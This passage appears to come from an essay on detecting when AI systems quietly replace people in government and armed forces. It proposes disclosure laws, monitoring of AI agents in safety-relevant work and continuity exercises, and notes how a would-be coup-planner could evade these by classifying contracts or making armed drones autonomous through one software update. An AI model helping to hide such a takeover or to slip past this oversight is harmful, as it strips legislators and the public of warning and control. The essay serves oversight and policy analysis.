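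Laws could require disclosure within days rather than in an annual report. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends that AI companies track how many experiments their agents run, how long these last and how often they fail, and that monitoring cover agents in critical or safety-relevant work. Laws could also require governments to notify legislators before a machine takes over a job that involves force. The American dockers' contract already requires employers to give notice of new technology, so such a duty is at least workable between two parties who don't trust each other.

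Continuity exercises, in which an organisation rehearses working without some of its people, could give the most direct warning. A sensible government would try working without the police on a small scale before planning to govern without them. The shutdown plans that American federal agencies already publish are similar, since they estimate how many employees would have to keep working. If an agency's estimate fell by half in two years and the law hadn't changed, it would be worth asking what was now doing the work. Moon and Boudreaux also recommend the reverse exercise, which checks whether an organisation still has the people and knowledge to take decisions back from AI.

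These replies are only partly convincing. Someone planning a coup will ignore disclosure laws, and a government can classify its contracts or stop publishing them. A sudden halt in publication would be suspicious, but governments also classify things out of habit. Secret programmes have usually needed engineers and contractors who might talk, and AI could reduce the need for them too.

Software updates are the hardest case. Suppose an army owns 10,000 armed drones, each with its own pilot. If the drones have the right sensors and computers, one update could let them find and attack targets by themselves, with no new contract or delivery to notice. The army would have bought the drones years earlier, when everyone could truthfully describe them as remotely operated. Observers would get more warning by counting every armed machine that an update could make autonomous, even though many would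 never receive one.
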